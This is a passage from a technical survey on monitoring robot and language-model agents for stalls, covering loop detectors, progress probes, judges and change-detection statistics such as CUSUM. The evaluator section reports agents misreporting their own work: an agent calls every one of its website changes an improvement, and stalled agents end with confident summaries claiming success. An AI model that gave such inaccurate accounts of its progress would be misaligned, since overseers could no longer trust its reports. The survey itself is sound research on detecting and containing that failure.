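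A policy can also carry on as if a failed step had worked. *SAFE* shows runs in which the gripper misses an object but the policy still makes the placing movement. A progress probe uses the same activations that produced the movement, so it may estimate that the task is almost complete. With p = 1, the alarm comes only at step (1 + δ)μ, and the probe is no better than a timeout. This may have happened in the pouring task, since the arm can finish its movement correctly while the beans lie on the table.

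That is a failure without a stall, and most failures in these experiments are probably of this kind. *Failure Prediction and Classification* classified the failures of two policies across four combinations of policy and test set. Robots that were stuck or made no progress accounted for 12 to 30 per cent of the failures. The rest included displaced objects, bad placements and wrong targets. An overall AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how well a monitor detects stalls.

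### Monitoring phases instead of percentages

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) represents progress as a named phase, such as "pick", "handover" or "place", instead of a percentage. It uses the instruction and the last eight camera observations to estimate the current phase, the probability of a failure and the probability that the task is complete. Because it doesn't use the policy's activations, it doesn't automatically share the policy's mistakes.

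Phases have to be labelled by hand, so training starts with 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The network learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of commands, to infer the commands from the change between two views, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. It then learns the three outputs from a small set of labelled runs.

With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.1 per cent of the time. A version of Robometer that Ajith and colleagues retrained on 100 labelled runs reached 91.7 per cent. Detecting failures required more data. With 52 runs, RoboMonitor's average precision for failures, which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds, was 45.9 per cent, below Robometer's 59.4. With 100 runs, it rose to 72.0, above Robometer's 67.7. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model for robots that Google released in July 2026, reached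 32.5 per cent when given a few examples in its prompt.

Phases could serve as milestones for an inactivity timer if they are stable. One model, trained only on the last observation in each window, changed its estimated phase without reason between 15.2 per cent of pairs of neighbouring observations. Training on every observation, with penalties for inconsistent estimates, reduced this to 5.0 per cent. Because some wrong changes remain, the timer should restart only when a phase appears for the first time.

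RoboMonitor also needs such a timer. If the robot stops moving, all eight observations soon look the same, and the outputs stay constant however long the stall lasts. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the frozen scene itself looks like a failure.

Ajith and colleagues connected RoboMonitor to a system that starts a recovery movement when the monitor reports a failure. The results for 40 runs of each task were:

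| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Detected | 15 | 11 |
| Recovered | 13 | 11 |
| Runs completed | 35 | 39 |

There were no false recovery triggers in 40 runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent of runs. The experiment shows that a monitor can be useful without catching every failure, if the robot can correct the ones the monitor catches.

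### When calibration fails

The threshold for these monitors should be set using scores from whole runs. An engineer can record the highest score of each successful run and apply the conformal quantile rule to these maxima, as for timeouts. Ranking individual steps limits false alarms much less. If 5 per cent of steps in successful runs exceed the threshold, a run of 100 steps has five such steps on average, and most successful runs could trigger an alarm. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from undisturbed calibration runs. It notes that counting warnings in those same runs only checks the calibration, and that estimating the false-alarm rate requires new runs.

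SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time, so it compares a run with successful runs at the same step. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its score stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − α. But SAFE's main test calibrates on familiar tasks and then monitors new ones, so there is no reason to expect the new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

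The progress probe has a similar problem even on familiar tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues calibrate its threshold on held-out demonstrations, but the monitor later scores the policy's own runs. If the policy works correctly but takes 10 per cent longer than the demonstrations, a perfect probe gives every healthy run a final score of 0.1. Adding more demonstrations doesn't help, so the engineer has to measure both μ and δ on successful runs of the policy.

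Li and colleagues measured such errors using a threshold that 10 per cent of planning steps in successful runs should exceed. When they calibrated it on one set of tasks and used it on another, 39 per cent of steps exceeded it. Calibrating within the same set reduced this to 15.6 per cent when the monitor only observed. When a high score also made the robot plan again sooner, the figure rose to 33.3 per cent, because the robot planned most often in the situations that produced high scores. A progress monitor that triggers retries changes its own data in the same way, so its calibration runs need to include the retries.

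## Detecting stalls in language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program around it, usually called a harness. The model receives the task and the history so far and outputs a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to edit. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. An agent with one part of a larger job, such as making a failing test pass, is therefore a subtask policy. Its state is the text in its history and everything its tools can change, including files, databases and websites.

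A stall is fairly easy to detect when a language-model agent repeats itself, but much harder when the agent produces a new plan or edit at every turn.

### Turn limits and the loops they miss

Most frameworks for building agents come with a timeout that counts turns instead of seconds. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops with an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, and AutoGen has configurable stopping conditions. Developers can also set time or token budgets. According to LangChain, the default limit is 25 steps in LangGraph, its framework for agents whose steps form a graph. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* page explains that runs often reach the limit because of an infinite loop, but complex graphs can also reach it naturally. Choosing the limit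 raises the same problems as choosing any timeout.

A limit also has to count the right thing. Hou and colleagues searched for infinite agentic loops, which are paths in an agent's code that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code before anyone runs it:

1. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, changes of state and limits.
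2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others. This includes links that the framework creates without a visible loop in the code, such as one agent handing over to another.
3. It finds every cycle in the graph that contains a costly call or makes the history grow.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count.
5. It asks a language model to discard candidates that are clearly harmless.

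In 6,549 repositories, the first four steps found 340 candidate loops, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. They later found seven more that the tool had missed. The researchers established that these loops have no effective limit, but they did not establish how often the loops run away in practice.

The rule in step 4 reflects the difference between liveness and safety. A loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools will end "eventually", but only if the model does stop. In one confirmed case, an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responds to each empty reply by adding a message that requests a real output and calling the model again, with no limit on retries.

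Limiting each run of an agent does not limit how many times the agent is run. Suppose an agent may take 10 turns per run, and an evaluator sends its work back until the result is good enough. Each run ends within 10 turns, but the number of runs is unlimited. Capping the evaluator at five rounds limits the whole cycle to 50 agent turns. Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, found in 17 of the 68 loops.

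### Detecting repetition

A turn limit doesn't distinguish useful turns from wasted ones, so many harnesses also look for repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a looping action as a step whose tool call and result are both identical to those of an earlier step in the same run, ignoring differences in the formatting of the call. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the coordinates (3, 0), and repeats the search twice without marking that server as visited, so the search can only return the same coordinates.

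Chen and colleagues measured how often agents loop on CodeGym, a set of programming problems solved through tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when it could read its full history, and in 57.3 per cent when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens. Lost memory is part of the cause. In a separate test, deleting the record of the latest call raised the chance that the agent would immediately repeat that call from 3.3 to 48.8 per cent.

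Runs that loop fail more often, but a single loop is an unreliable sign of failure. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 34.3 per cent of runs. It failed in 47.6 per cent of the runs that looped and 11.7 per cent of those that didn't. An alarm at the first looping action would have caught about 68 per cent of the failures but also interrupted about 24 per cent of the successful runs.

Practical detectors wait for more repetitions. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, part of a platform for coding agents, is on by default and can halt a run. It looks for five patterns:

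- the same action with the same result, at least four times;
- the same action ending in an error, at least three times;
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress;
- two action–result pairs that alternate for at least six cycles;
- repeated errors because the history no longer fits into the model's context.

Other harnesses differ in what ends a streak of repeated calls. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), any call with different arguments ends it. The harness inserts a reminder after five identical calls and stops the run after eight identical failures. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares each call with the last 20, so the repeats need not be consecutive. It catches loops within three repetitions. In OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a tool's streak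 continues if the agent uses other tools in between, but resets if the agent changes the tool's inputs.

These details determine whether a detector catches an agent that edits a file and reruns the same failing test eight times, making a different edit each time. The rule that requires consecutive calls never raises an alarm, because the agent edits the file between test runs. OpenHands' rule for alternating pairs does not apply either, because every edit is different. The detector with the 20-call memory can raise an alarm at the third test run. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the second test run is already a loop if its output is identical to that of the first, but a changing timestamp in the output would hide it. None of these rules measures whether the edits are getting closer to a solution.

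The evidence suggests that looser matching does not solve this. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments and the same result. With the full history, about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's runs contained at least one near-duplicate. The odds of failure in those runs were 0.68 times the odds in the other runs, whereas runs with exact loops had 1.62 times the odds of failure of runs without them. Agents often try several similar inputs as part of careful exploration.

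### Healthy repetition and varied stalls

Some exact repetition is also correct behavior. An agent that has started a one-hour build may check it every minute and get "still running" each time. By the strict definition, every check after the first is a loop. One remedy is to treat such calls separately, and the documentation page *loop detection* lists a special detector for known polling calls that show no change of state. But an unchanged state does not prove that the build has stalled, so the agent needs a deadline for the build rather than a limit on the number of checks.

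A detector that ignores the results of an agent's calls causes further false alarms. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it makes the same call with the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4 per cent of one model's samples and 28.9 per cent of another's. Its example is an agent that entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the agent was moving through a text-based maze, it could have been making progress, because each command could have taken it to a new room.

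Checking for repetition can also miss stalls, which is the more serious error, because an agent can fail to make progress without repeating itself. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer actions that had ended loops over the actions repeated in them. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but the success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Most of the loops had wasted steps in runs that would have failed anyway. The success rate rose more for larger models, by about seven percentage points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

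Detecting a loop during the run did not help much either. The success rate was 21.7 per cent when a stuck detector ended the run and 23.7 per cent when it sent the model a reminder, compared with 25.1 per cent without a detector. With 300 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Another version blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the block.

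A stalled agent may also report that it has finished. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), OpenHands marks a conversation as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call. An agent that stops before completing the task and writes a confident summary can therefore end with the same status as one that succeeded.

### Monitoring the model's hidden states

Repetition detectors use only the agent's calls and results, but the model's internal activations might reveal a stall earlier. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, by comparing two monitors that run alongside the agent. One prompts the same model, after every second step, to judge whether the reasoning is on track, looping, drifting or stuck. The other is a linear probe, similar to those used on robot policies, which estimates the probability of a problem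 from the activations in layer 28. When either monitor detects a problem, it adds advice to the agent's next prompt.

The probe separated healthy from degraded steps with an AUROC of 0.840, but this figure comes from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. It is also the result for the best of four layers, and the others scored between 0.72 and 0.78. In a later run, Khan and Khan collected only three degraded examples and could not calculate an AUROC. The labels came from the language-model monitor, not from people, so the probe learned to reproduce the judgements of a monitor that reads the text. Its demonstrated advantage is that it added no measurable computing time, while the language-model monitor added about 11 per cent.

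Khan and Khan ran six reasoning tasks three times under each condition to see whether the advice helped, and had Gemma score its own answers. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | Language-model monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Start-up design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
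| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Choice of database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

Most of the probe's average comes from the liar paradox task, and without it the average falls to about 0.16. Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help with open-ended tasks and those prone to loops, but not with structured ones. Their results for individual tasks do not support this, since the probe averages 0.37 over the two structured tasks, not 0.00 as their summary states. In a further test on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the language-model monitor's advice did not improve results. The study shows that such a probe takes little compute to run, but it does not yet show that the probe detects stalls reliably.

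### Evaluators that mistake stagnation for progress

A better probe or a stronger judge would still rely only on the agent's text and activations. In July 2026, Park and Choi tested whether this is the main limit on detecting stalls (*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, 2026). They gave an agent a small website and asked it to increase sign-ups. In each cycle the agent changed the site, and an evaluator then accepted the change or restored the last accepted version.

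A simulator calculated the true number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. The agent could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network.

The agent's model, tools and task stayed the same, and only the evaluator changed. In one version, the agent judged its own work. In another, a stronger model read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups. The third version accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator handled three runs of six cycles. The last two columns of the table give average sign-ups, which started at 33.3.

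| Evaluator | Changes without improvement accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 30 of the changes brought no gain, so its verdict gave no information about which changes helped. The strong judge did better, yet 4 of the 9 changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 3 real improvements. Eighteen cycles are too few to tell whether it was better than chance. The evaluator in the last row scored perfectly because it used the simulator's result as its rule.

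In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 over the first three cycles, as the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button. It then added customer quotes and similar decoration, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The agent still recorded all six cycles as improvements. An inactivity timer set to raise an alarm after three cycles without a new high in sign-ups would have done so at the end of the sixth.

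Park and Choi also ran a control task in which success was visible in the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The strong judge made no mistakes on this task, while half of the changes the agent accepted when judging its own work achieved nothing. This suggests that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information, not because it was a weak model.

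The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. The size of the effect depends on the simulator, which Park and Choi designed so that plausible additions often do harm. They argue that this matches experience with real websites, where many promising ideas fail when tested. They also changed their main measure after registering it. The original counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and there were none, because every unhelpful change the evaluators accepted did harm.

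### Where to measure progress

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a monitor should measure progress toward the goal directly. If the goal is a passing test, the harness should run the test instead of relying on the agent's report. If the goal is more sign-ups, the monitor needs access to the sign-up records. A judge that reads the transcript can be enough when the transcript contains everything relevant, and Park and Choi cite a coding study in which such a judge detected cheating well. But a program is safer where it can do the checking. Park and Choi also cite a study of such tasks, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably caught false claims of success.

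The agent must not be able to alter the measurement. A test file the agent can edit, or a progress log it writes itself, is only another form of self-report. The monitor can also withhold its figures from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to work out the formula and optimise for that instead of the task. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had been accepted, final sign-ups averaged 110, compared with 113 when it also received the figures.

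An external measure can still be the wrong one. In one cycle the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and simulated sign-ups rose by 7. The strong judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. A real business might well have preferred that decision, but the experiment counted the change as one of three improvements the judge wrongly rejected.

Real measurements are also slower and noisier than the simulator's. If a site gets about 100 sign-ups per cycle from independent visitors, the count has a standard deviation of about 10, and the difference between two cycles has one of about 14. A real gain of 7 would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single comparison. For the gain to reach twice the standard deviation of the difference, each cycle would need about 17 times as many visitors. With steady traffic, the monitor would have to wait about 17 times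 as long for each verdict.

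## The trade-off between detection delay and false alarms

Every progress monitor has a setting that controls how readily it raises an alarm, such as the length of a timeout or the wealth threshold in a betting-based test. With a less sensitive setting, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but detects real stalls later. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the mid-twentieth century as quickest change detection. In the basic problem, observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and a test has to detect the change quickly with few false alarms. The theory gives lower bounds on the detection delay of any monitor and shows how much the delay grows when false alarms must be rarer.

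### Two ways to limit false alarms

The average run length is the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing is wrong. The probability of false alarm is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm in a healthy run. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a monitor cannot usefully control both. If the probability of false alarm is below 1, some healthy runs never trigger an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They recommend controlling the probability of false alarm where a false alarm is unacceptable, and the average run length where occasional false alarms are tolerable.

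A useless monitor can still have a long average run length. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 in nine healthy runs out of ten, and at step 350,000 in the tenth, has an average run length of about 35,000 steps. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, therefore adds a second requirement that the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations be at most n/γ, where γ is the required average run length. With γ = 36,000, a healthy slope robot that needs 1,800 steps has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The two kinds of limit are thus almost equivalent for a subtask that ends, but they differ for subtasks that run for a very long time or repeat indefinitely.

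Delay also needs a definition, because it depends on when the change happens and what the monitor observed before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes two standard measures. Gary Lorden's is the average delay for the worst moment of change and the worst history before it. Moshe Pollak's also uses the worst moment but averages over all histories without a false alarm, so it is never larger than Lorden's.

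When the probability of a false alarm is limited, the average detection delay can be infinite. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) studies monitors that are given no definition of healthy behaviour in advance. For such a monitor, slipping half the time may be normal for the robot, so in most runs where the robot slips at that rate from the start, the monitor must never raise an alarm. A few hundred steps of better progress at the beginning cannot completely rule out that the robot has always slipped this often, so the monitor may also never raise an alarm after a real decline, which makes the average delay infinite. The paper therefore states a delay that the monitor achieves with high probability instead of an average. A contract that specifies a rate of progress avoids this problem because it defines healthy behaviour.

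### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page published the best-known test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. Suppose the slope robot slips with probability 1/4 when healthy and 1/2 when stalled, and that the change is sudden. The test then works as follows:

1. Start a running total at 0 and choose an alarm threshold b.
2. After each step, compute a score, which is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability in a stall divided by its probability in a healthy run. A slip scores ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.693, and a forward step scores ln(0.5/0.75) = −0.405.
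3. Add the score to the total. If the result is negative, set the total back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches b.

A slip followed by two forward steps takes the total from 0 to 0.693, then to 0.288, and then back to 0, since 0.288 − 0.405 is negative and a negative total is reset to 0. Without the reset, a long healthy stretch would drive the total far below zero, and a stall would first have to bring it back up to zero.

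In a healthy run, the average score is −0.131, so the total stays near zero. In a stall, it is

0.5 × 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.144.

This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It measures the average evidence for the stall that one observation provides, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The total therefore reaches the threshold after about b/0.144 steps.

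The link between b and the run length is easiest to derive with a betting argument. At every step, a new gambler joins with one coin and from then on bets everything on a stall. Each slip doubles a gambler's money and each forward step reduces it to two thirds. The bet is fair when the steps are healthy, because 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1, so after n healthy steps the gamblers together have n coins on average. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when their total reaches γ coins. The total at the alarm is at least γ, and on average it equals the number of steps taken, so the average time until a false alarm is at least γ steps. The same argument shows that the chance of a false alarm within n steps is at most n/γ.

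This is the Shiryaev–Roberts test. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, whose fortune is e raised to the running total. With b = ln γ it never raises an alarm before the Shiryaev–Roberts test does, so its average run length is also at least γ. Putting the two relations together gives

delay ≈ ln γ / (Kullback–Leibler divergence).

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same two relations, with the run length before a false alarm growing in proportion to eᵇ and the delay in proportion to b. For γ = 35,000, which allows about 5 per cent false alarms in a healthy run, b is 10.46 and the delay is about 73 steps, with a standard deviation of about 33. Making the run length ten times longer adds only 16 steps to the delay, because each observation in a stall multiplies the evidence by a typical factor and the evidence therefore grows exponentially.

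The guarantee is conservative because the true average run length for these slip probabilities is roughly ten times eᵇ. Lowering the threshold until simulated healthy runs average 35,000 steps before a false alarm can reduce the detection delay to about 50 steps.

Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is asymptotically the best possible as the allowed run length grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. Later work proved that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal for every run length. The worst case is a change that begins while the running total is at zero.

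Detection delay depends far more on the divergence than on the run length. If the slip probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, each step adds 0.0064 nats of evidence, and reaching the same threshold takes more than 1,600 steps. At that slip probability the robot needs only about 2,250 steps for the whole journey, so it may well arrive before a monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

CUSUM also requires the engineer to specify in advance what a stall looks like. With the scores above, the total rises on average only when the slip probability exceeds 0.37, so the test reacts slowly to milder slowdowns. Xie and colleagues describe variants that consider many possible post-change distributions at once but need more computation.

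### Keeping false alarms rare for ever

A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a further cost, as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove. The delay then has to grow with the logarithm of the time that passed before the change. For every large t, some change between t and 2t has an expected delay of order

ln(t/α) / (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

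where α is the allowed probability of a false alarm. This holds even for a monitor that knows both distributions exactly and lacks only the moment of change.

The proof divides the time from t to 2t into t/d windows of d steps each. In a healthy run, the probabilities of an alarm in each window add up to at most α, so at least one window has an alarm probability of αd/t or less. Suppose a stall begins at the start of that window. To detect it within d steps, the monitor must be likely to raise an alarm in a window where it would almost never raise one in a healthy run. Only the d observations in the window can account for this difference, so together they must provide about ln(t/(αd)) nats of evidence. As t grows, the window's share of α shrinks and the required evidence increases, so d has to grow.

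If the slip probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and α is 5 per cent, the formula gives a delay of about 65 steps for a stall that begins at step 600, 97 for one at step 60,000, and 129 for one at step 6 million. These figures indicate the scale, but the constant that Liu and colleagues prove is smaller, about 0.23 times the formula for this α. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, for a change at a late step t, the best achievable delay is close to ln t divided by the divergence.

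The gambling analogy shows how a monitor can come close to this. If the starting coins of all gamblers who will ever join add up to 1, their combined money is a non-negative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. If every gambler starts with a whole coin, the same calculation controls the run length instead. Liu and colleagues let the starting amounts shrink almost as slowly as a finite sum allows, roughly like 1/(s ln² s) at step s. The gambler who joins at step 601 then starts with about 0.00003 coins and must reach 20, which takes about 94 steps on average with slips at 1/2. A gambler who knew that the stall would begin at step 601 could start with the whole coin and would need only 21 steps.

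The experiments compare this design with an earlier betting monitor that learned one bet over the whole run. On simulated data whose mean jumped by one standard deviation, the earlier monitor's median delay was 24 observations when the change was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 healthy observations. Across the simulated tests, the new monitor's delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the healthy period became 2.7 times longer. On a stream of photographs that suddenly became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images for the new monitor and 245 for the earlier one.

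### The slope robot's alarms side by side

The table lists alarm times for the robot that enters the slope with a = 1/2 near step 600 and gets stuck there. Each monitor's setting limits false alarms on flat ground to about 5 per cent. The actual rate is below 1 per cent for the window test and CUSUM because their settings come from cautious bounds.

| Monitor | Alarm near step | Steps after the slope begins | Knowledge it needs |
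|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 1,920 | 1,320 | Usual arrival times |
| Inactivity timer | 870 | 270 | Distance to the goal, usual time per unit |
| Window test | 850 | 250 | Distance to the goal, usual drop over 200 steps |
| CUSUM, tuned to slips at 1/2 | roughly 850 | roughly 250 | Slip probability when healthy and when stalled |
| Informed bettor | 755 | 155 | Slip probability at every distance |

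Measuring distance saves more than 1,000 steps, by far the biggest gain in the table. Knowing the whole slope saves about another 100.

CUSUM takes 73 steps to detect a sudden change in slip probability, but roughly 250 to detect the gradual rise on the slope. For more than a hundred steps after the robot enters the slope, slips are still too rare for CUSUM's total to rise on average. The informed bettor uses the slip probability at each position on the slope, so it can gain evidence from small increases that CUSUM treats as healthy. It also doesn't have to allow for an unknown starting time, because the robot's position shows when to begin betting.

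A wrong estimate of healthy behaviour causes false alarms, while a wrong estimate of the stall only delays detection by the bettor or CUSUM. An engineer who can take only a limited number of measurements should therefore measure healthy runs first.

Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, similarly argue that a safety monitor's balance of false and missed alarms depends strongly on the information it has about the system's uncertainty. They learn a model that gives a range for each transition probability, and their monitor uses the values in those ranges that make the risk highest. This protects against underestimating danger but leads to more false alarms when the ranges are wide.

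### When a gradual stall begins

The delays in the table count from the edge of the slope, following the convention of Giacobbe and colleagues. Other starting points are just as defensible. An operator might say that the stall begins when the robot has lost half its speed, near step 740, or when it has almost settled at distance 6, near step 1,000. The choice changes the comparison:

| Stall counted from | Informed bettor | Window test | Timeout |
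|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the slope, step 600 | 155 | 250 | 1,320 |
| Half speed, step 740 | 15 | 110 | 1,180 |
| Almost settled, step 1,000 | 245 early | 150 early | 920 |

The monitors rank in the same order of speed under all three conventions, but the ratios between their delays change. The timeout is about 9 times as slow as the bettor by the first convention and about 80 times as slow by the second. By the third, the two faster monitors raise the alarm before the stall starts, so a strict evaluator would count their alarms as false. Published delays for gradual failures are therefore comparable only if they are measured from the same starting point.

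The theory of change detection mostly assumes a sudden change to one fixed distribution. Liu and colleagues also tested their monitor on gradual drift, but their theory does not cover it. Xie and colleagues survey methods for changes that arrive in several phases, each with its own distribution, where an alarm in any phase counts as a detection. They also mention nuisance changes, which a monitor should ignore, such as a climbable slope when the contract only requires arrival. The contract should name the lowest acceptable rate of progress, so that a stall begins when the average rate falls below it, even if nobody can observe that moment directly.

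### Dividing a deadline over a chain of subtasks

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose a task has five subtasks like the robot's journey on flat ground, each with a mean of 1,800 steps and a standard deviation of 73. If their durations are independent, the whole task takes 9,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 73 × √5, or about 163. In 95 per cent of healthy runs, it finishes within about 9,270 steps. Adding the five subtasks' separate 95 per cent limits would give 9,600, which is too high because all five are rarely slow in the same run.

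With a task deadline of 10,500 steps, the slack is 10,500 − 9,270 = 1,230 steps. A fallback, such as an operator who takes over, also costs time. Let r be the extra time that the fallback needs compared with a healthy policy finishing the same subtask, and let d be the detection delay. One stall fits the deadline if

d + r ≤ slack.

If r is 800 steps, the alarm must come within 430 steps. On the slope, the window test meets this limit by taking 250 steps, while the timeout far exceeds it. A timeout is also slowest when the stall begins early. If a robot gets stuck at its first step, the alarm comes only after the full 1,920 steps.

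The engineer should take d to be a delay that the monitor rarely exceeds, such as its 95th-percentile delay, because a monitor with an average delay of exactly 430 steps would miss the deadline in a large share of stalls.

It is better to keep the slack in a common reserve that any subtask can use, because dividing it equally would give each subtask only 246 steps, too few for the fallback. One stall on the slope leaves 180 steps in the reserve, which is not enough to repair a second stall in time. The system should update the reserve after every subtask and, once it is too small for another repair, respond to any further alarm by reporting that the deadline can no longer be met.

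### Dividing the false-alarm allowance

False alarms add up along the chain as well. If each of five monitors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is at most 5 per cent. This union bound holds even if the monitors watch the same sensors and tend to fail together. Giacobbe and colleagues use the bound to monitor several conditions of one certificate. If the monitors are independent, the exact figure is 4.9 per cent, only slightly below the bound.

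The subtasks' shares of the false-alarm budget need not be equal. For a bettor who knows when a stall could begin, the delay is about ln(1/δ) divided by the information per step, where δ is the monitor's share. If all stalls are equally likely, the total delay is smallest when each subtask's share is proportional to 1 divided by its information per step. Suppose stalls in four subtasks carry 0.144 nats per step and a subtler stall in a fifth carries a tenth of that. Equal shares of 1 per cent give delays of about 32 steps for each of the four and 320 for the fifth. Dividing the same 5 per cent by the proportional rule gives the fifth subtask 3.6 per cent and the others 0.36 per cent each, which reduces the fifth's delay to about 230 steps and raises the others' to about 39.

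A subtask that recurs for ever, such as a daily delivery, would use up any fixed allowance. One solution is to give the k-th run the share

6δ / (π²k²).

These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. Giacobbe and colleagues divide a monitor's starting wealth among new betting accounts in the same way. With δ = 5 per cent, the first run gets 3 per cent and the hundredth gets 0.0003 per cent. If the slip rate suddenly rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the informed bettor's delay grows from 24 steps in the first run to 88 in the hundredth and 152 in the ten-thousandth. Halving the share from run to run, as Cao and colleagues suggested, would increase the delay in the hundredth run to about 500 steps.

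The alternative is to limit the run length. With a constant share of 1 per cent per run, the delay stays at 32 steps, and there is on average at most one false alarm per hundred runs. An operator who can check a camera image in a few seconds will probably prefer this to a monitor whose delay grows every month. If each false alarm stops a production line, shrinking shares may be preferable despite the longer delay.

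### Broken promises and broken assumptions

A subtask contract applies only when the policy starts in one of the contract's entry states, and it may also assume something about the surroundings, such as level ground. A progress alarm does not show whether the policy violated the contract or these conditions were not met. The right repair depends on which happened, since retraining a policy does not help if the previous policy keeps leaving the robot in the wrong place.

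The monitor should record the starting state when the obligation opens and check whether it lies in the contract's allowed entry region. If it lies outside, the contract did not cover that run, and the first thing to examine is the previous subtask's exit. If it lies inside and the environment met the contract's assumptions, the failure counts against the policy.

Counting runs that start outside a policy's entry region together with those that start inside it can make a good policy look bad. Suppose a policy is specified to succeed in 95 per cent of runs from every state in its entry region, and it does. If one run in ten starts outside the region and all of those fail, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per cent. An engineer who looks only at outcomes would conclude that the policy fails almost three times as often as specified.

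Even with the right runs selected, the evidence builds up slowly. If the failure rate from allowed starts rises from 5 to 15 per cent, each run provides about 0.07 nats of evidence. A bettor who knew both rates would need about 43 runs to turn a wealth of 1 into 20.

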